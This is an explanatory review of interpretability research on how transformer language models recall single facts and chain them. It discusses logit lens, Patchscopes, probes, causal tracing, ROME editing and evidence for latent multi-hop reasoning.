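# How language models combine stored associations with compositional computation

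## What counts as stored association and what counts as composition

A large language model is a neural network, nearly always of a design called the transformer, that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In training it learns many links, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", that Paris is the capital of France, and that "cold" is the opposite of "hot". Models also answer questions that seem to need more than one link, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have been trying to find out how. The network may have learned the answer to the whole question as a single link, or it may work out an intermediate result and use it to reach the answer. Psychologists have long debated similar distinctions in people, between retrieving meanings and integrating them, and between associative and rule-based thought.

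Suppose a model answers "froid" when asked for the French for the opposite of "hot". The two words may have appeared together often enough in the training text, for example in vocabulary lists, that the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) link them directly. Or the model may compute "cold" and then translate it. If x is "hot", f maps a word to its opposite, and g translates English into French, then both routes produce g(f(x)), but only the second computes f(x) along the way.

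A *stored association* is a link from an input to an output that training has written into the weights. *Compositional computation* means computing an intermediate value, f(x), and applying a further operation, g, to reach the answer, g(f(x)). In *direct computation*, which some papers call idiomatic, a model gets from x to g(f(x)) with no detectable f(x) in between. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studied tasks of the form g(f(x)) and found that models use both compositional and direct computation. Some of these tasks used a set of 2,398 English words and required the model to give each word's opposite in Spanish, German or French ("excessive" to "insufficient" to "insuffisant").

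The route through "cold" also relies on memory. The model can't deduce "cold" from the word "hot", so it must have learned that pair, as well as the translation of "cold" as "froid". The post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* locates the first of these lookups. In models of various sizes and designs, it identifies components that map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south". The contrast is therefore between a single lookup and several combined lookups, where the result of one is the input to the next, rather than between remembering and reasoning.

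The middle value need not be "cold", because a model could also translate first and then take the opposite, going from "hot" to "chaud" to "froid". For tasks where the steps work in either order, Khandelwal and Pavlick look for both possible middle values. A model can also use more than one route at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers a two-step geography question, and found a two-step path operating alongside a shortcut.

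### Why a right answer does not reveal the route

The older term "compositionality" comes from philosophy and linguistics, where it usually refers to the principle that the meaning of a complex expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) separate two readings of this principle in *From Frege to ChatGPT*. The first is a claim about meaning, that the meaning of the whole depends only on the parts and their arrangement. The second is a claim about psychology, that people who understand a sentence actually assemble its meaning from the parts, using rules they know tacitly. The first claim could be true of a language even if its speakers didn't assemble meanings this way.

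The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated the distinction between stored association and composition with a toy language, which Russin and colleagues retell. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), which make 100 sentences such as Fa and Gb. One speaker might know the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining a name to a predicate, while another might understand the same sentences by knowing 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. W. V. O. Quine and Crispin Wright doubted that evidence could ever distinguish such speakers. Evans thought it could, in principle by examining their internal states and in practice by teaching them a new sentence, Fz, and checking whether they now understand Gz and Hz. The speaker who knows word meanings will understand them, having learned what z means from Fz, but the speaker who knows separate facts will have learned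 only one more fact.

The same holds for "froid". A table that lists the French for the opposite of every English word gives the same answers as a model that finds the opposite and then translates it. The closest equivalent of Evans's test would be to tell the model that "blick" is a new word whose opposite is "cold", and then ask for the French for the opposite of "blick".

Results on SCAN, a task that Lake and Baroni devised in 2018 and that Russin and colleagues describe at length, show how much depends on the choice of test items. A network learns to turn commands such as "walk left" into sequences of actions, from a set of about 20,000 possible commands. When the researchers split the commands randomly into training and test items, standard networks scored almost perfectly. When "jump" appeared in training only as a command on its own, the recurrent networks in the original study got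 about 1.2% of test commands such as "jump twice" right. The random split alone would have suggested that those networks had learned a rule they do not seem to have learned.

This sort of test is harder to run on large language models, because they are trained on so much text that nobody can easily check what is new to them. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives this as the reason researchers build artificial datasets. Even when the items are known to be new, success shows only that a compositional route is available, not that the model uses it for familiar items. A model that passes the "blick" test can compose an opposite with a translation when it has to, but it may still look up "froid" directly when the word is "hot".

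Failures are similarly limited as evidence. Khandelwal and Pavlick measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of cases where a model gets the combined question wrong among those where it gets each step right on its own. A large gap shows that knowing both steps is not enough to combine them. A gap of zero would be much less informative, because a model that had memorised every pair like hot–froid would also have no gap.

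It is therefore necessary to distinguish compositional behaviour from compositional processing. Russin and colleagues treat the behaviour as a sign of the processing and warn against using it as the definition. If compositional processing meant only giving the right answers to new combinations, calling a model compositional would describe its answers without explaining them. They do think behaviour is enough to settle whether networks can generalise as people do, but that finding out how they do it requires examining their internal workings. In a 2024 survey by McCurdy and colleagues, which Khandelwal and Pavlick discuss, compositionality researchers agreed that current analyses of internal representations are insufficient for evaluating models, but disagreed about whether current behavioural analyses are sufficient.

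### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to.

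Each layer has two parts. *Attention heads* move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The *MLP layer* (for "multi-layer perceptron") then transforms the vector at each position without looking at the others. If one leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation, the update at layer l is

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the sum of what the attention heads write and m(l) is what the MLP layer writes after reading the stream with the heads' contribution already in it. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One run from input to prediction is a *forward pass*.

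A single head has some inner structure that matters for the example. What it writes at position i is a weighted sum over positions j:

h(i) = Σ A(i,j) · W · x(j)

In an attention head, the weight A(i,j) sets how much position i draws from position j, and the matrix W determines how the head transforms the vector at position j. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separate. In an antonym head, W maps "hot" to "cold". Attention heads can therefore transform the information they move, and a stored association can sit in a head as well as in an MLP layer.

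The simplest stored association needs no layers. A model that only turns a token into a vector and multiplies that vector by the output matrix can only predict the next token from the current one, and training pushes its predictions towards the frequencies of word pairs. Full-sized transformers also contain this direct path, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that it helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that no grammatical rule covers.

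Composition needs multiple layers, so that later layers can use what earlier ones write. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays available unless another layer deletes it. An early layer can write "cold" and a later one can turn it into "froid". Because outputs are added together, a direct link from "hot" to "froid" can contribute to the same final scores, which is one reason the two routes are so hard to separate.

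A model can also compose by writing out intermediate steps. If it first writes "the opposite of hot is cold", every later prediction can use the intermediate value in the text. This makes a great difference to performance. According to Russin and colleagues, a GPT-3 model scored 16.7% with an ordinary prompt on a version of SCAN that tests compositional generalisation. Newer prompting methods, which include asking the model to work step by step, raised the score to 99.7%. Anyone can read written steps, but it is harder to work out what happens within one forward pass, where the only traces are vectors.

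### Reading vectors and changing them

The simplest way to read a vector is the *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. The vector h(l) at layer l is multiplied by the output matrix U, and softmax turns the resulting scores U·h(l) into a ranking of the vocabulary (*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, 2025). If "cold" rises to the top in the middle layers and "froid" replaces it near the end, that looks like composition. A concept might surface in any language, so the Aya-23 study adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold to reduce false matches. Khandelwal and Pavlick score the intermediate value by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on.

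The lens can find only what the vector holds in the format of the output vocabulary. It works badly in early layers, where its output is often hard to interpret. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the model itself to decode the vector. The method runs the model on the prompt of interest and copies the vector at a chosen position and layer. It then runs the model on a second prompt, written to draw out the desired information, and replaces a vector in that run with the copy. The second prompt might be "Tell me facts about X", or a list of words each repeated after an arrow, so that the model repeats whatever the inserted vector stands for. When the researchers followed the last word of "Alexander the Great" up through the layers, the early readings were of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and only later of Alexander.

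A Patchscope shows that a model can derive a piece of information from a vector, which is weaker than showing that the vector contains it. The layers after the insertion keep computing, which gives the method its power but also lets them supply information the vector never held. If we insert a vector for Texas in place of X in "The capital of X is", the reply "Austin" may come as much from the second run as from the first. The procedure does guarantee that nothing else from the original prompt gets in.

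A *probe* is a small separate classifier. The researcher collects vectors from many inputs, labels each with the property of interest, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy on fresh inputs suggests that the vectors contain information about the property. But the probe may have learned the task on its own, by memorising or by picking up irrelevant cues. Millière describes a check by Hewitt and Liang (2019), which trains the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, where only memorising can help, and measures how far its accuracy falls. If the fall is small, the original success is little evidence about the model. Probes also need a list of categories in advance, which is awkward when the middle value could be any word in the dictionary.

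All of these methods read information from the model's activations, but none of them shows that the model uses it. "Hot" and "cold" appear together so often that a layer might add "cold" to the stream whenever "hot" is mentioned, whatever the question. "Cold" would then be readable in the stream even if a later layer produced "froid" directly from "hot". Khandelwal and Pavlick write that logit-lens signals on their own "do not guarantee causal use". Elazar and colleagues (2021), whose work Millière reports, provide some evidence for this concern. They removed particular linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. Information that a probe could decode with high accuracy did not always matter much to the predictions.

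Showing that a model uses an intermediate value requires intervening in its computation. *Ablation*, or knockout, sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average value, and the experimenter checks what the model can no longer do well. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, which allows a more specific prediction. For example, an experimenter can run the model on "the French for the opposite of hot" and on "the French for the opposite of big", then replace the activation that seems to carry "cold" in the first run with the one that seems to carry "small" in the second. If the answer changes from "froid" to "petit", the model was using that value. Ablation could have shown only that the answer got worse, which almost any damage would cause.

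Lindsey and colleagues carried out a swap of this sort on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such a specific change is hard to explain if the Texas features played no part in producing the original answer. It is less certain how typical this case is, because their method finds features through a simplified stand-in for the model, and they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

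### Three tests

A claim that a model composes, rather than looks up, has to meet three demands of increasing strength.

*The intermediate value is represented.* Some vector encodes "cold" (or "chaud") before the model outputs "froid", as judged by a logit lens, a Patchscope or a well-controlled probe. Failing to find an intermediate value is weak evidence that there is none, because current methods decode only part of what vectors hold. Calling a computation direct therefore only means that no one has detected an intermediate value.

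*The intermediate value is causally used.* Changing it changes the answer in the way the supposed second step predicts. Similarly, on Shea's (2018) philosophical account of representation, which Millière applies to language models, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information in its task, and the system can get the feature wrong. The last condition suggests a further experiment, which Giulianelli and colleagues ran in 2018 on a pre-transformer network. Where the network had chosen the wrong verb form, they shifted the activations that encoded the subject's number towards the correct value, and its accuracy improved. A negative result doesn't prove that the value is normally unused, because a model with a parallel shortcut may still answer "froid" after an experimenter erases "cold".

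*Other operations can reuse the intermediate value.* If the model could only turn its representation of "cold" into "froid", getting from "hot" to "froid" through "cold" would hardly differ from following one long stored link. If the model can also use that representation to translate into German or find a synonym, it has parts that it can recombine. This applies Evans's test with Gz and Hz to representations inside the network. Patching can carry out the test by keeping the intermediate value and changing the operation that follows, or by keeping the operation and changing the value.

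According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* on a personal website, Lindsey and colleagues ran this last test on something close to the running example. They exchanged, one at a time, the operation (antonym for synonym), the word it applied to ("small" for "hot") and the language of the answer, and the review reports that the exchanges worked well. A second-hand summary is weak evidence for the details, but the result is consistent with other work. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a series of models trained on different mixtures of languages had nearly identical internal representations across languages, with language-specific decoding emerging only in later layers. In models like those, French, German and Spanish could share one value for "cold", and putting it into French would be a separate, late step.

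## Recalling a single stored fact

A simple factual prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model must supply the attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by" and the attribute is "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces prompts like this through GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. For each model, the study used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

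In this account, early MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation then moves to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in later layers bring the matching attribute from the subject to that position, where the model predicts "Apple".

### From the subject to the answer

Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so in "Beats Music is owned by", the model processes the name without access to the words that specify which fact is needed. At this stage, it seems to retrieve many facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's vector and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "Award". The researchers then measured the share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding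 common words. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

The researchers stopped the last position from attending to parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time, to find out when information from those parts reaches it. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers, even when the relation and the subject appeared in a different order.

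For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the eventual answer as its top-ranked token, compared with 31.3% for MLP output. When attention extracted the answer this way, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads were not just copying the most prominent word. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment, since its rate fell by up to half when Geva and colleagues gave the heads subject vectors from early layers.

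Some heads also seem to store facts of their own, as the antonym heads do. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights alone linked a token in the subject's name to the answer. These figures are approximate because they depend on interpreting vectors and weights in terms of the output vocabulary.

### Weights as an associative memory

One explanation of how a matrix can hold facts is the linear associative memory, which Kohonen and Anderson described in 1972. Each fact has a key vector k(i) for the input and a value vector v(i) for the output, and the memory is the sum

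W = Σ v(i) k(i)ᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a grid that multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key. Multiplying W by one of the keys gives

W k(j) = v(j) (k(j)·k(j)) + Σ v(i) (k(i)·k(j)), where the sum runs over all i other than j.

If every key has length 1 and all the keys are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly v(j). If the keys overlap, each of the other values is also added to the result, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the jth key.

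Suppose the memory holds two facts, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Let the keys be (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 1) for the Space Needle, and the values (1, 1) for Paris and (1, −1) for Seattle. The outer product for the first fact is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and the one for the second has rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their sum, W, has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying W by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is Paris, and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (1, −1), which is Seattle.

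If the Space Needle's key is instead (0.6, 0.8), its dot product with the Eiffel Tower's key is 0.6. The rows of W become (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), and the Eiffel Tower's key returns (1.6, 0.4), which is Paris plus 0.6 times Seattle. The dot product of this result with each city's value is 2 for Paris and 1.2 for Seattle, so the memory still gives the right answer. But if the memory also stores another Seattle landmark, Pike Place Market, with the key (0.6, −0.8), the Eiffel Tower's key returns Paris plus 1.2 times Seattle. The dot products are then 2 for Paris and 2.4 for Seattle, so the memory gives the wrong answer.

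Interference limits how much an associative memory can hold, because at most d vectors in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) puts the limit for reliable linear recall at roughly the dimension of the keys. A language model can tolerate some interference, because the right answer only has to score higher than the others. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that shallow transformers can combine several associative memories to store a nearly optimal number of facts. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) summarises this result as capacity growing in proportion to the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors.

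An MLP layer has two matrices, and without normalisation its output is

m = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

where x is the vector it reads and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Mor Geva and other colleagues proposed in 2021 that such layers are key-value memories, in which each neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output weights supply the associated value. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge has one large weight leading to an "in San Francisco" feature.

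*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the activity of all the neurons together as the key and W_out as the memory matrix. On this view, a fact is spread across many neurons. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti and colleagues, 2023) also treats a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories.

Researchers have since built MLPs to hold a chosen set of facts and placed them inside transformers. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), these transformers reached over 99% accuracy on a measure designed to rule out memorisation in the attention weights. But the method required changes to the architecture, including removing residual connections, so it shows that an MLP can serve as a fact store, not that ordinary models use theirs this way.

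### Tracing and editing facts

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where real models retrieve facts. They ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), such noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues then ran the model a third time, keeping the noise but resetting one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If this restores much of the probability of "Seattle", the vector carries information that the answer depends on.

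Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts in these MLP layers. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes a key k* for the subject by averaging over several contexts, and searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. It replaces the matrix W with

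W′ = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

The bracket (v* − W k*) is the difference between the desired value and W's current output. C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the directions that keys usually occupy and limits the edit's effect on other facts. In the two-landmark example with keys at right angles, C is the identity matrix and has no effect. Changing the Space Needle's stored location to Paris then changes a single weight from −1 to 1. Both keys now return (1, 1), so the Space Needle's stored location is Paris and the Eiffel Tower's is unchanged.

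In 7,500 test edits on GPT-2, the editing method ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact). After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which suggests that the edit did more than attach a new word to one prompt.

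Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed, although the earlier results had seemed to confirm that tracing located where the model stored its facts. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME edits that model by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

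They suggest this is because layers add to a shared residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have written. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. If editing works at nearly every layer, success at one layer is little evidence that the model stored the fact there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* makes a similar point with an example where edits appear to strongly support a location but the localisation fails.

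Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing "Paris" pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". Rewording a prompt about the Space Needle moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are isolated examples, but they are a problem for any method that edits one fixed layer.

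The disagreement between tracing and editing varies from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing predicted the best layers to edit very well in LLaDA (correlation 0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33). Other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a bad tracing method probably doesn't explain the weak result in Dream. Some editing research still uses tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick seven consecutive layers in each version of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo2 that it edits. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) finds that editing methods that rely on causal tracing tend to disturb similar but unrelated facts.

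### Other model families

The early experiments all used GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran versions of the tracing and knockout tests on 17 models, including Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen and smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring vectors pointed to early MLP layers at the subject's last token, as in the earlier experiments. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at that token also had a large effect.

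The other tests do not all agree. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but kept either the MLP or attention in its corrupted state, to see how much of the recovery depended on each. In a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, keeping the MLP corrupted removed about 84% of the recovery, and keeping attention corrupted removed only 8%. They think this test underestimates attention, because information can get around a blocked attention layer by other paths. Setting the attention output of five consecutive early layers to zero in Qwen did substantially reduce the share of subject-related words among the model's top 50 tokens.

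Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. Their results could also mean that attention prepares the key for an MLP lookup. "Pietro Mennea" takes four tokens, and attention has to combine them before the last token can represent the whole name. Blocking attention would then prevent recall even if the MLP held the fact. They list the way models split names into tokens as one possible cause of the differences between models. The differences don't follow model families neatly, since in the same test LLaMA 3.1 8B depended on early MLP layers and LLaMA 3.2 3B on early attention. The general account, in which a model enriches the subject and then extracts an attribute, may hold in all these models, but the claim that early MLP layers store the facts is much less well supported outside the GPT family.

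### Adding up weak cues

If the subject's vector holds dozens of attributes, the model needs a way to bring out the right one. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) explain this partly as simple addition. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each component's output raised or lowered the scores of possible next words, and they split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

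Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads attend to "country of" and raise the names of countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the final position raise countries in general. If the subject adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain", then "Italy" has 4 points and the other two have 2 each, although neither the subject nor the relation alone puts "Italy" ahead.

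The heads that read the subject still extract their usual kind of attribute when the prompt requires a different one. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues also patched the heads that read the relation and found no average loss in performance, which suggests that these heads barely depend on the subject. On this evidence, the relation contributes to the answer partly on its own, and not only by guiding the extraction as Geva and colleagues described. However, the dataset was small and handwritten, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

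This account may also help explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". A head that reads B from an enriched A does not let the model retrieve A from B. Similarly, multiplying the memory matrix W by a key returns its value, but multiplying W by the value does not generally return the key. Meng and colleagues found the same asymmetry with ROME, which needs two separate edits to change a fact in both directions.

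### Relations as linear maps

Another possibility is that each relation acts as one fixed operation on the subject's vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated each relation r by the function

LRE(s) = W_r s + b_r

Here s is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and the result should match the final vector from which the model reads its answer. The researchers estimated the matrix W_r by measuring how small changes in s alter the final vector, averaging over eight examples, and scaling up the estimate because it was too small. If "plays the instrument" works this way, the same matrix should take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Carol Jantsch to "tuba".

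Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and for 48% of them the linear function reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. It did much worse when applied to the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had added information to it. Inverting the function gives the change to the subject's vector s that should make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and they report that such edits can control the model's output. But some relations that the model handles well, such as the CEO of a company, had no good linear approximation.

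Later work suggests that these functions are less specific to their relations than they first appeared. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each function to the subjects of every other relation and found that the functions extract broad properties. For example, the function for the country of a capital city and the function for the country of a food both extract "country of X".

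Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, measured how highly the answer ranks in a readout of the subject's vector that uses no information about the relation. Across 28 relations in the open model Olmo-3-7B, this rank had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the linear function worked. Linear functions therefore seem to succeed largely where the subject's vector already contains the answer. The scores are also flawed because existing methods check only the first token of an answer, which is "University" for most of the universities that the model predicts.

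### Is recalling one fact already composition?

A model could combine the subject and the relation into a single key and look up the answer in one step, which would make the fact a stored association. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an MLP memory of this kind that takes the sum of two token vectors and returns the attribute for the pair. A model could also retrieve many facts about the subject and use the relation to select one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives constructions in which the subject's vector contains a separate answer for each relation, and either an MLP or a set of attention heads selects the one required.

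Real models seem closer to this second design, and the enriched subject vector meets the three tests for an intermediate value fairly well. Researchers can read attributes from it, and replacing it with an earlier version disrupts the answer. It appears to be reusable, because the vector for Miles Davis can supply both his instrument and his birthplace. Reuse is also supported by the finding that, for about half the relations tested, a single linear function works for most subjects.

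However, this is a weaker kind of composition than going from "hot" to "froid" through "cold", where the model has to translate an intermediate result. The vector for Beats Music may already contain "Apple", in which case the model only uses the relation to extract it. Consistent with this, the answer's average rank before extraction is about 1,000 in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, which puts it in the top 2%. Where no linear map works, as with company CEOs, later layers may do more of the computation, but the linear map's failure doesn't show what they do.

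The model may also need to combine tokens before it can retrieve anything about the subject. Facts about Michael Jordan aren't associated with "Michael" or "Jordan" alone, so the model has to combine the two to find them. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) distinguishes combining features from recalling facts, and describes how one MLP layer could do both at the "Jordan" token. Recalling even a single fact can therefore involve joining the parts of a name, looking up its attributes and selecting one. A chain of facts also requires the model to use that attribute as the subject of another lookup.

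## Chaining stored facts within one forward pass

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the *bridge entity*, the unspoken middle item that answers the first part of the question and is the subject of the second. Each fact in the chain is a *hop*. A chain of k hops starts from an entity e(0) and applies one relation after another:

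e(i+1) = r(i)(e(i)), for i = 0, …, k−1

In this example e(0) is Dallas, e(1) is Texas and e(2) is Austin.

On the sequential account, the model works through the chain in order across its layers. Early layers add information to the vector for "Dallas" until it encodes Texas. Attention heads carry this to the last position in the prompt, and later layers look up the capital. If this is right, the bridge (Texas) should be readable in earlier layers than the answer, changing the bridge should change the answer, and longer chains should need more layers. Alternatively, the model may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts.

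### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The clearest evidence that a commercial model can use a bridge comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features, each of which is active on few inputs and often represents a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they graphed how strongly the active features affect each other and the output, removed minor connections, and grouped features with related meanings by hand. They kept the original attention patterns fixed, so the graph traces the features' effects but doesn't explain why an attention head attends to "Dallas".

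In the graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activate a group of Texas features, with some help from the word "state". The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the two groups raise the score for "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features, which promote that word. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" features, bypassing the Texas features.

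The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by pushing groups of features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals. The place and the relation therefore have partly separate effects on the answer.

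The swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" also worked with other places. Features for Georgia, taken from a prompt about Savannah, produced "Atlanta". Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", respectively. Some places outside the US needed a stronger intervention. These results meet all three tests for an intermediate value, because the model represents the bridge, uses it, and can apply the same later step to other places.

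It is less clear how much the two-step path contributes to the answer in an ordinary run. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's representation of Texas and chose how strongly to activate its replacement, so the swaps show that the two-step path can outweigh the direct one, but they don't show that it normally does.

### Earlier evidence from thousands of questions

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had already looked for bridges in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights), using 45,595 prompts that covered 52 types of two-hop question. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They point out that if a model stores the answer to the combined question separately, correcting its stored fact about Stevie Wonder's mother will not change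 that answer.

The test of the first hop applied the logit lens to the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the log-probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. It compared this with the result for a phrase that doesn't refer to him, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The correct description would score higher half the time by chance. At the best layer, it scored higher than a description with a different song in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. When the relation changed instead, the figures were 63% and 76%.

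For the second hop, they asked whether strengthening the bridge would make the model treat the two-hop prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They moved the vector x in the direction that most increased the score for Stevie Wonder's name, R(x):

x̂(α) = x + α ∇R(x)

They then calculated whether a very small increase in α from zero would bring the next-word probabilities for the two prompts closer together. Again at the best layer, it did so for 64% of prompts in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. The smallest model passed both tests on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. Only the first hop clearly improved with model size.

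Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. For up to 23% of the types, the evidence for both hops was strong. For example, when asked for the president of the country with a particular national anthem, all three models passed the first test (with a different anthem for comparison) at least 92% of the time at their best layer.

The second test records only the direction of a tiny change, so 64% isn't the share of questions that the model answers in two steps. The test also examines one layer at a time, so it could miss computation spread over several layers. The timing of the first hop is also a problem in the smallest model, where the signal from changing the song peaked in the final layer. At that point, the vector for the song title can no longer affect any later position, so if the bridge appeared only then, the model could not use it to find the answer.

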